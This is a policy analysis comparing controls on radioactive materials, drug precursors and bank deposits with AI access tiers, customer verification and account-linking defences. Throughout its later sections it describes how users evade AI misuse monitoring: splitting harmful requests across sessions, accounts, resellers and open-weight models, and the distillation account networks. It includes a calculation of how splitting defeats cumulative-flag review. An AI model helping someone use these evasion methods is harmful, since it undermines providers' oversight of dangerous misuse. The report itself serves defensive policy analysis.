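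The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection* (2026) proposes relaxing some rules for the more dangerous categories. Staff with unescorted access would no longer have to repeat their background check every ten years. Since the requirement took effect in 2013, no repeat check has led a licence holder to revoke anyone's access. They may deter some people or prompt them to leave before being checked, but this record is poor evidence that repeat checks find dangerous insiders. Employers would still have to remove someone when they learned of a problem. The NRC plans to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

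Staff checks matter because a licence usually goes to an organisation rather than to each person who works there. In April 2019, police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radioactive devices from his employer, which held a licence. According to a court filing that GAO cites, he intended to release the radioactive material at a shopping mall.

### OpenAI's tiers for security work

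With AI access tiers, the company that approves a customer usually also runs the model, so it can check the approval in its own records at every login, and a forged copy would be useless. The company could still approve an impostor, as one state did in 2015, or someone else could get into an approved customer's account.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 with an automated identity check. In April it announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also added higher tiers for people willing to give more proof that they work in cyber defence. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the top tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions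 on sensitive security tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Blue gives approved customers OpenAI's general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking that a repair works, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Red also covers confirming that a flaw can be exploited and penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's system with permission. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that only "trusted customer partners" can get Red. That term leaves OpenAI wide discretion over who qualifies.

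Individuals must pass a check of their government identity document, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their device. Since 1 September 2026, they have also had to log in with a physical security key, or hardware passkey. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members without one keep their ordinary ChatGPT account but lose the extra access. These checks tie the account to a real person but don't establish whether that person is honest.

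Organisations have been able to attest instead that their own login systems resist phishing, an easier option that SecurityBrief UK reported in May. OpenAI therefore relies partly on customers' declarations about their own security.

Some safeguards still apply after a user is approved. Under the rules reported in May, OpenAI still blocked verified users' requests for help with credential theft and similar abuse, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. The most permissive model came with stricter monitoring. OpenAI was also more cautious about offering the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber through other companies' platforms, where it could see less about who was using the model and why, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*.

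These tiers limit the type of work but apparently not the amount. A radioactive materials licence caps how much material its holder may possess, but the public descriptions of Daybreak mention no cap on how many systems an approved firm may test. Omitting a cap is probably sensible, because volume is a poor way to tell attackers from defenders, but it means that an approved firm working far beyond its client list has to be caught through monitoring.

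### Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Axios put the number at about 40. Inviting members makes an impostor unlikely, but it excludes most of the world's defenders. Even with so few organisations, if each let 50 employees use the model, about 2,000 people would have access, and any of them could do what the Arizona technician did.

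By November, Anthropic had replaced this arrangement with two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Since everyone can already use the underlying model through Fable, the licence controls who gets the lighter safeguards. An attacker who gets around Fable's safeguards would have much of what Mythos offers without applying, so how useful the checks on Mythos applicants are depends on how well Fable's safeguards hold.

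### Tiers for the life sciences

Biomedical access to Mythos is one of the few access tiers for biology in a general-purpose model. OpenAI announced another alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, a special access programme that would give vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted model.

Developers of specialised biological tools have used tiers for longer, often for commercial reasons. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, on the company's servers. Users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. This arrangement is odd from a security point of view, because the more trusted users receive the version that Google DeepMind can't monitor or take back.

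| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What monitoring remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Security customers that OpenAI approves | General models with fewer refusals on defensive work | OpenAI hosts the model and still blocks clearly harmful requests |
| Daybreak Red | "Trusted customer partners" | Specialist work, including authorised attacks | OpenAI hosts the model and limits it to authorised work |
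| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply successfully | The same model as Fable 5.2, with lighter safeguards | Anthropic hosts the model, so it can log use and end access |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Users with a non-commercial affiliation | A copy of the model | None built in once the user has downloaded it |

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four risk levels

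In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed a more systematic arrangement for biological tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) bases the checks on how dangerous the tool is and on whether the user downloads it or uses it through a host.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
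|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Above level 1, hosting a tool reduces the required check by one step, because the host can notice unusual use and keep the safeguards in place. To be accepted as an identifiable, legitimate user, a person needs little more than a working email address and a credible affiliation. To show a reason for access, the user would also have a video call or present a government identity document, and provide evidence of scientific work, such as publications. To check a specific project, the developer would look at funding documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

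Developers would assign the level themselves. They would consider how the tool could contribute to misuse and whether it was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. A model that predicts whether proteins will interact might be level 1. One trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory results would be level 4. A developer who wants many users has a reason to choose a low level. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there are no established best practices for assigning levels.

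DNA synthesis companies often require a signature from the customer's biosafety officer for risky sequences. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks in their framework because a design on a computer still has to be made in a laboratory. This argument is weaker for downloaded models. The framework would forbid users from passing on tools at levels 3 and 4, but a contract cannot retrieve a file that someone has already shared.

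Carter and Butchello developed the framework from case studies, expert interviews and a workshop. They did not test whether the checks would stop an impostor. GAO's three site visits suggest the result would depend heavily on who made the video call.

### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that universities, hospitals and company laboratories do most of the vetting. It argues that software cannot reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so it is better to check whether its designer is trustworthy. The paper calls its three layers of checking "tiers", although every user passes through all of them.

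The researcher applies through their institution, which confirms their identity and vouches for the project. The model's host then screens the researcher's designs for similarity to known pathogens and harmful functions. It also checks over time whether each user's behaviour matches their declared research. A vaccine developer who generates proteins resembling those of influenza would trigger an alert, but a reviewer would see that the proteins fit the declared work. If someone who had declared a study of mitochondria generated the same proteins, the host would investigate more closely. A person would have to review the case before the host suspended or revoked access.

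An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused a tool could lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would share a list of banned users and institutions so that nobody could move to a competitor. The threat of losing access would encourage careful vetting, but it could also discourage an institution from reporting its suspicions. Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them, which would give established institutions considerable power over outsiders.

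Unlike a shared list of banned users, the NRC's online system records who has permission. GAO's shell companies were new, so they would have passed a check against a list of known offenders but failed one against a register of valid licences. Feldman and colleagues also propose that hosts keep a list of trusted institutions, which would probably do more than a ban list to stop fake applicants.

The proposal borrows from rules requiring banks to identify customers and monitor their transactions. Feldman and colleagues think hosts could adopt it immediately without new legislation. A trusted employee could still abuse their access, since an institution's staff may be no better than an outsider at recognising a competent colleague's intentions.

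### Differential access for cyber defenders

Both biology proposals base access on whether a user is safe. In June 2025, researchers proposed a cybersecurity strategy called differential access, which also considers how much a user's access would help defence. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and controls on use, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a few selected defenders, so that defenders would get some benefit even at the strictest level.

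Which defenders should get access depends on whether an organisation can use the capability securely and how much other people rely on that organisation. A large cloud company may meet both criteria. A small hospital or water company may be critical to its community but have hardly any security staff, so giving it a powerful hacking model could create a new risk without helping much.

The researchers suggest helping such organisations without giving them access. A government or developer could keep the most capable system to itself and use it to test hospitals, utilities and others for weaknesses. Each organisation would get a list of problems to fix instead of a tool that could be used to attack someone else. Far fewer people would need vetting, but each organisation would still need staff to make the repairs.

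Project Glasswing was close to another of their suggestions, which was to give a small group of important defenders early access to look for flaws. OpenAI's programme looks more like their scheme for authorising large numbers of security researchers. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem when deciding on access, which favours a maintainer of widely used software over an equally honest consultant with three clients.

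### What the companies have published about results

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it has rejected, how often approved users have misused their access, or how many approvals it has revoked. OpenAI's figure of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams was the programme's planned size. Without counts of rejections and violations, outsiders cannot tell whether a low number of known incidents reflects careful vetting, effective monitoring or a failure to notice misuse.

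Anthropic has published more about the benefits. It keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Early access gives defenders an advantage only if they fix flaws before attackers find them. The ledger cannot show how many attacks the restrictions prevented.

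No one seems to have published a covert test of how an AI company admits users, like GAO's tests of controls on radioactive materials. The testers would need permission to use false identities, but the test would be safer than GAO's because there would be no dangerous material to return.

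## Splitting purchases and splitting use

Thresholds and licences usually limit what one customer can get from one seller in a set period. A buyer can evade such a limit by splitting a purchase into parts that each stay under it. Sellers and officials respond with aggregation, or adding up the parts. GAO's investigators exploited a lack of aggregation when they arranged to buy two category 3 radioactive sources that together made a category 2 quantity.

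### Four ways to split a purchase

A buyer can split a purchase over time by taking the permitted amount and returning when the period ends. The buyer can also split it among sellers by visiting several shops on the same day, or among buyers by recruiting other people to purchase in their own names. The buyer can also split it among substitutes, by using modest amounts of several materials that each have their own threshold or by replacing part of a controlled material with an uncontrolled one.

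Illegal drug producers have split their purchases of pseudoephedrine over time, among sellers and among buyers in a single scheme. In what American police call smurfing, an organiser sends a group of people from pharmacy to pharmacy to buy tablets within the legal limit, and pays them in cash or drugs. If 20 people each buy the nine grams allowed in 30 days, the organiser gets 180 grams without anyone exceeding the limit. Buyers who know what the tablets are for are committing a crime, but each sale looks like an ordinary purchase.

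American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers who want to hide cash keep each deposit below that amount. Banks call this structuring. Companies that make DNA to order are vulnerable to the same tactic. When researchers divided an order for a dangerous virus's genetic material among many suppliers, most of them filled their part.

Splitting among substitutes can turn into displacement, a complete switch to another material, supplier or method. The National Academies committee warned that terrorists could give up explosives altogether, and pointed to recent attacks with knives, firearms and vehicles. Records of chemical sales, however complete, would not help against such attacks.

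### Look-back periods and shared sales records

The usual defence against splitting purchases over time is to add up everything a customer has bought within a look-back period. For pseudoephedrine, the period is the previous 30 days, counted back from each purchase. A limit that restarts on the first of each month is easier to calculate, but it allows a customer to buy the full amount on the 31st and again on the 1st.

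A longer look-back period catches more of the buyers who spread out their purchases, but sellers must then keep personal data for longer, and a larger number of honest customers will reach the limit. A patient buyer can also take the full allowance in every period. Nine grams every 30 days comes to about 110 grams a year. The American limit on toxins avoids this problem because it applies to the amount a researcher holds, but it relies largely on the researcher's word.

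Splitting among sellers is harder to stop because no seller can see what the others have sold. The National Academies committee described tracking purchases from several sources, online and in physical shops, as a challenge for any control on explosives ingredients. To address this for pseudoephedrine, many American states have linked shops' electronic logs through the National Precursor Log Exchange. The shop assistant enters details from the customer's identity document before the sale. If the sale would take the customer over the limit, the system shows an instruction to refuse it and records the refused attempt.

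Group buying is a more serious gap than shops outside the system. The database shows whether a particular person has bought too much. If an organiser sends 20 real people with genuine documents, it will correctly show that none of them has. Stricter identity checks would stop people who use false documents, but not these buyers. GAO concluded in 2013 that group buying had limited the usefulness of tracking systems against drug labs.

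Finding the organiser means looking for connections between buyers, such as the same four people visiting the same three pharmacies within minutes of each other, month after month. Police can search the sales records for such patterns, but usually only after the group has the tablets. Some of the people they find will be relatives or colleagues who bought the tablets because they had caught the same cold.

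### Laws that make splitting an offence

A government can also make splitting a crime in itself, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the goods or money were for. American law forbids people to break up cash transactions to avoid the bank's report, even if they earned the money honestly.

In the best-known case, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and came to pay with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report the payment. He asked to avoid that, so an employee took him round the local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now have to prove only that a person knew about the reporting rule and split the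 money to avoid it.

Similarly, the federal drug statute makes it a crime to receive or distribute a listed chemical in units small enough to escape the record-keeping rules, if the person does so to evade them.

These laws give police grounds to act before anyone has made a drug or a bomb. But someone still has to notice the pattern, and police need evidence of intent, which is hard to get when the purchases have a plausible innocent explanation. The laws can also catch people they were not aimed at. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 investigations in which the tax authority had seized money over suspected structuring, and found that in 91% of them the money came from a lawful source. Many of the owners ran small businesses that took a lot of cash. Congress has since largely limited these seizures to money connected with some other crime.

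Reports of suspicious patterns require less proof. An American bank that suspects structuring must tell the Treasury if at least $5,000 is involved, and it must not warn the customer. The reports go to one office, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can compare what different banks have noticed. But banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million of them in the 2023 financial year, so many that investigators can follow up only a small share. Shops that sell chemicals have less to report, because when an organiser uses many buyers, each sale may be too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

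### How AI users can split their requests

All four kinds of splitting have equivalents in AI.

| Kind of splitting | What a chemical buyer does | What an AI user does | Who could add up the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | Buys the full allowance each month | Asks each question in a new session | The provider, for as long as it keeps records |
| Among sellers | Visits several shops | Uses several AI companies or cloud platforms | Only companies that share information |
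| Among buyers | Recruits other people | Uses many accounts or a reseller | A provider that can link the accounts |
| Among substitutes | Uses another chemical for part of the job | Uses an open-weight model for part of the task | Nobody, for the part done on the user's own computer |

New sessions should be the easiest to deal with. In a new session, the model may have no record of what the same user asked in earlier ones, but the provider can examine the whole account for as far back as it keeps logs. Google's cloud platform keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain highly capable models, according to Ansari, compared with OpenAI's usual 30. If someone asked one dangerous question a week, a provider with a 30-day log would have four or five of them on file at any time. The user would still have all the answers, because information isn't used up and doesn't spoil.

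Some users already split their work among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the people OpenAI banned were increasingly using several models. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. Such users may be choosing the best model for each task rather than trying to hide anything, but either way neither company can examine the whole project.

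Even a single model can have several sellers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon rather than to Anthropic. Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the companies that make the models. Routing services also connect customers to many models through one account. They may present their own credentials to the AI company, so it does not learn who the customer is, and they can send one customer's requests to several companies.

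Part of a task may never reach a hosted model. Erik Jones and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed in 2024 that people can complete harmful tasks by combining models that are each safe alone. Ansari notes that there is no shared monitoring if one of those models has open weights and runs on the user's own computer. Some networks divide a request among volunteers' machines in different countries, so each operator handles only a fragment.

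### Account networks used to copy models

In 2026, AI companies and the US government disclosed how extensively some organisations had used many accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids others to distil its models without permission and does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies that wanted Claude's answers had to use accounts that hid who they were.

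Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) described larger campaigns. The table lists the main figures, all Anthropic's own counts and attributions.

| Company | Period in which Anthropic counted | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | About 24,000 | More than 16 million |
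| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Two main pools, the first with nearly 5,000 | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period | More than 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | No figure | More than 12.1 million |

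Anthropic had also written to two US senators in June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter linked almost 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two totals could count some activity twice.

In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies also said the companies deliberately spread the work over several providers so that no single one would detect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign against its models that began in early July.

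A limit on each account would have done little, because the average account's use could have passed as legitimate. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Many ordinary users send more than that in a morning. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. That is a lot for one person, but two programmers using coding agents could plausibly send as many. Anthropic saw the pattern only when it looked across accounts and found variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times.

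Much of this traffic went through resellers called "transfer stations", which sell access to American models in places where the developers do not. Many of their customers only want help with programming or translation. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had made more than 50,000 sales, and that another reseller listed a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

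Copying a model takes far more exchanges than most kinds of dangerous misuse, so it leaves a much larger pattern to detect. But the networks built for copying also serve small customers, and someone who needed only 100 dangerous answers would leave much less evidence.

### One hundred requests on ten accounts

In the earlier example of someone seeking help with a biological weapon, the attacker needed 100 requests and monitors had a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of at least one catch was 99.4%. Now suppose that the attacker spreads the requests evenly over ten accounts. There are still 100 requests, so the chance of at least one catch is still 99.4%. But each account makes only ten of them:

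Chance that one account survives = 0.95¹⁰ = about 60%

On average, six of the ten accounts finish their work without being caught. If the provider closes only the accounts it catches, the attacker loses four accounts and keeps most of the answers. Splitting the work greatly reduces how much the attacker loses each time an account is caught, although it doesn't make a catch less likely.

Linking the accounts reverses this. The next table assumes that the first catch immediately closes the account and every account linked to it, and that the attacker gets answers only to requests made before the catch.

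| Which of the ten accounts the provider links | Chance that a linked group survives | Average number of answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% for each account | 76 |
| Pairs | 36% for each pair | 61 |
| Two groups of five | 8% for each group | 35 |
| All ten | 0.6% | 19 |

A single account would also get 19 answers on average, so linking all ten removes the whole advantage of splitting. A provider that links the accounts only into two groups of five, without realising that both groups belong to the same attacker, still cuts the attacker's answers by more than half.

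The attacker could also replace accounts as they close, and would then lose about five accounts on average while getting all 100 answers. If each replacement cost $20, the total would be around $100, a small expense for a reseller that budgets for bans. The total would be much higher if every new account required a new person with a genuine identity document.

The calculation favours the provider by assuming that monitors judge every request separately. Some monitoring depends on an accumulation of mildly suspicious requests, and splitting weakens it. If the provider reviews an account after 20 flagged requests, an attacker who sends 100 such requests from one account will trigger a review, but one who sends ten from each of ten accounts will not. Splitting then makes detection less likely as well as less damaging to the attacker.

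### Linking accounts through identity, payment and behaviour

CNAS groups the available evidence into four categories: what the customer requests, who the customer is, where the traffic comes from, and how the account is used over time. An AI company that serves its own customers directly has nearly all of this information, but a determined customer can falsify much of it.

Identity binding, which ties each account to a verified person or organisation, makes large networks of accounts hard to build. A pool of 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 people willing to lend their names, or 5,000 convincing forgeries. Identity binding is a much weaker barrier to someone who needs ten accounts, because anyone who can organise a group to buy pseudoephedrine from pharmacies can recruit ten people. As with those purchases, the documents would be genuine and every check would succeed.

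Resellers often use stolen keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the AI company. An identity check does not detect this, because the account belongs to a real and innocent business. Several people can also share one account. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers do not have to do this. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people creating fraudulent accounts had exploited those routes most. Special access for security researchers can therefore attract the people it is supposed to keep out.

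Some evidence suggests that stricter admission helps. As of September, Anthropic had observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the general public. All the campaigns it had found targeted its generally available models. But Mythos has far fewer customers, and a company that wanted training data in bulk may have preferred models that were easier to reach.

Payment and timing can link accounts that have different names. The DeepSeek accounts that Anthropic described in February shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek activity to particular researchers there, and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Both were large organisations that had made mistakes, and a smaller group would have fewer opportunities to make them.

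Links of this kind also produce false alarms. Suppose 5,000 people at a university share a network address, and monitors wrongly flag one honest user in 1,000 each month. The chance that at least one of them is wrongly flagged in a given month is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the provider linked accounts by shared address alone and closed all of them after one flag, the university would lose access almost every month. A shared address might justify an identity check, but a ban should require several independent signs.

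Unlike a pharmacy, an AI company can compare the text of requests from different accounts. A reseller can disguise the customer and the route, but, as CNAS points out, the request still has to reach the model. Comparing requests works well when thousands of accounts send versions of the same prompt. Recognising that 100 differently worded questions belong to one project is probably much harder, and nobody appears to have published figures on how often a company can do so.

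Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. At the scale of Alibaba's campaign, that would leave about 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and a company can only measure the harvesting it knows about. Anthropic also defends against distillation by showing a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. This makes copied answers less useful for training another model, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted the answers themselves.

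### Sharing information between companies

If the attacker's ten accounts are at ten companies, no single company can link them. The American agencies therefore advise AI developers, cloud platforms and routing services to compare activity with one another. Some companies already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the forum to help detect distillation. CNAS noted in June that xAI, which makes Grok, was not a member, and it wanted the forum to include routing services too.

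Two areas of American law make companies cautious about sharing information on their customers. One is competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, and companies that exchange such information could end up agreeing whom to serve. In 2014, the competition authorities stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not be a problem, since the information is technical and does not involve matters such as prices. Congress added a legal exemption the next year. CNAS argues that distillation does not fit neatly into these arrangements, because it involves the abuse of a commercial service rather than malicious software or a break-in. A shared list of banned customers would raise a harder question than shared technical warnings, because one company's mistake could shut a customer out of all of them.

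The second law, the Stored Communications Act, limits what providers may disclose about their customers' communications and records. It has exceptions, including one for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but it is unsettled how they apply to routine sharing across an industry. CNAS recommends that the government issue guidance allowing companies to share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, but not personal information about legitimate users.

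A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. Companies can compare hashes without showing each other the text, much as online platforms already do to find copies of terrorist videos. An ordinary hash changes completely if one word changes, so the system would need a type that gives similar codes for similar text. Even then, comparing hashes would be better at detecting distillation, because it uses repeated prompts, than at detecting a small number of individual questions. The guidance would presumably also have to settle whether the hash of a prompt counts as part of the customer's communication.

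Banks are in a stronger legal position. The USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability when they voluntarily share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, if they register and follow certain rules. A government office also receives reports from all of them. An equivalent office for AI would hold more private information than deposit records. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether European and American privacy law permits it in the detail that enforcement would need.

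Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, also rates its 20 governance mechanisms against adversaries with three levels of resources in each of four roles: the developer of a model, the organisation that runs it, the user, and someone who retrains it. Spreading requests over many false accounts falls under the user's role. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against a user with the resources of a state. Account identity and request tracing were adequate in two of the six cases where they applied, partly adequate in two and inadequate in two.

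An adversary that runs the model itself is even harder to control. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a state that did so, and 17 were inadequate, mostly because they depend on the cooperation of whoever operates the model. Anyone with enough computing power who moves part of a task to an open-weight model is in the same position as that state.

These ratings are Ansari's judgements, not test results, and they lean towards optimism about how well the safeguards work against splitting among sellers. Where companies had built the same safeguard differently, Ansari generally rated the most protective version, because a regulator could require it everywhere. No regulator has done so yet, and a user can choose the company with the least protective version. Zhipu chose models with weaker safeguards in 2026, according to Anthropic's September report. It first tried to copy the cybersecurity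 skills of Claude Fable, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because its staff judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

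## What verification costs and whom it excludes

To link an attacker's accounts, a provider has to know who its customers are, and nearly all the customers it checks will be honest. The provider pays for some of this checking, but honest customers also spend time on it and give up some privacy, and some of them lose access.

AI companies appear to have published almost nothing on what verification costs, so most of the evidence comes from older controls. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) on drug precursors estimates how many hours each duty takes and prices the time at €35.65 an hour. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimates what 11 American banks spent in 2018 on checking customers and reporting their transactions. For AI, Wybitul gives the price of an online identity check.

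| Part of the work | Time or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one person's identity online | Under $2 | Wybitul |
| Checking a new bank customer | $5 to $44, $15 on average | GAO |
| Applying for a precursor licence | 4.7 hours for a small or medium-sized company, 8.5 for a large one | European Commission |
| Assessing that application | 9 hours of officials' time, or about €320 | European Commission |
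| Obtaining a customer's declaration of purpose | 3.6 hours for a small or medium-sized company, 2.1 for a large one | European Commission |
| Reporting a year's trade to the authorities | 19 hours for a small or medium-sized company, 55 for a large one | European Commission |
| Finding and reporting suspicious activity | About $300 to $18,000 per report | GAO |
| Waiting for permission to import or export | Weeks for exports, up to a couple of months for imports | European Commission |

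These figures are rough. The Commission's estimates of hours rest largely on a survey that 81 companies completed, and they oddly show smaller companies spending longer on renewing a licence than on getting their first one. GAO's 11 banks do not represent all banks. A tenfold difference in the table is probably meaningful, but a difference of a third may not be.

### Checking a name and judging a purpose

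An identity check is cheap because a government has already established who a passport's holder is. An online service only has to confirm that the passport is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. No office keeps a record of people's intentions, so a company has to work out for itself whether a stated purpose is believable.

In the European Commission's model, a small or medium-sized company spends about 137 hours a year obtaining 38 customer declarations. It spends less than five hours applying for its own licence, which it typically renews every three years. Across the EU, declarations cost companies €22.5 million a year, roughly 100 times what they spend on renewing licences and registrations. Some customers describe the end use too vaguely and have to fill in the form again, which delays the order.

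The Commission expects its proposed reforms to save €17.6 million of that €22.5 million. But online forms would cut the time for each declaration by only 36% to 40%. More than half of the saving would come from reducing the number of companies that have to collect declarations, from 3,460 to 1,201.

An AI company could check the identities of a million users for less than $2 million at Wybitul's price. Reviewing a laboratory or a security firm by hand is more like assessing a licence application, and at nine hours and €320 it would cost more than 150 times as much as an identity check. Even a bank, which asks fairly simple questions, needs over an hour to check a new business customer, compared with about half an hour for an individual, partly because it must find out who owns the business. A reviewer who contacted a security firm's clients would need longer. Manual review gives better evidence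 of what an applicant does, but not proof, since one of GAO's fake companies passed a site visit.

### A check at every sale

Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that bombers have used as an explosive. Under a law passed in 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security (2011) proposed registering everyone who buys or sells it and checking them against the government's terrorist watchlist. At each sale, the seller would confirm the buyer's registration number online or by phone and check their photo identification.

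The department estimated that this would cost between $300 million and $1.04 billion over ten years, with a central estimate of $671 million. Between 65,000 and 106,000 farms and other businesses would have had to take part, at an average cost of around $660 to $1,400 a year each. The department calculated that the programme would pay for itself if it prevented one attack every 14 years like the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people.

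Between 55% and 80% of the cost would have arisen at the point of sale, because buyers would have registered once but been checked at every purchase. The department expected each online check to take about as long as approving a card payment. But buyers often send an agent to collect the goods, and the seller would have had to confirm that the agent was acting for the buyer. If the buyer had not registered the agent's name, the seller would have had to do this by phone or in person, because letters and emails are easy to forge. Agents would not have been checked against the watchlist, and a buyer with a clean record and a valid driving licence would have passed every stage.

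Nobody has been able to compare these estimates with actual costs. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*, a page from the agency now running the programme, shows that public comments closed in December 2011 and that the next published step was a technical report in 2019. The Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed the rule as a long-term action. An AI company would avoid most of the cost of checks at the point of sale, because its software can check an account's permissions automatically with each request. It would spend more on reviewing what customers do once admitted.

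### Alerts and unused reports

One community bank in GAO's sample reviewed about 7,000 alerts about suspicious activity in 2018. It investigated 60 of them and reported nine to the US Treasury. This work cost about $5 per alert, or about $4,100 per report. At the eight banks that could separate the costs, monitoring and investigation made up 83% of the total on average, and completing the reports made up 7%.

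The cost of an investigation depends heavily on what a bank is looking for. The bank with the cheapest reports mostly found customers who had split up cash deposits, and it spent less than two hours on each case. The bank with the most expensive reports filed two about possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours. An AI company would probably see a similar difference between spotting thousands of copied prompts and deciding whether one biologist's questions fit the stated project.

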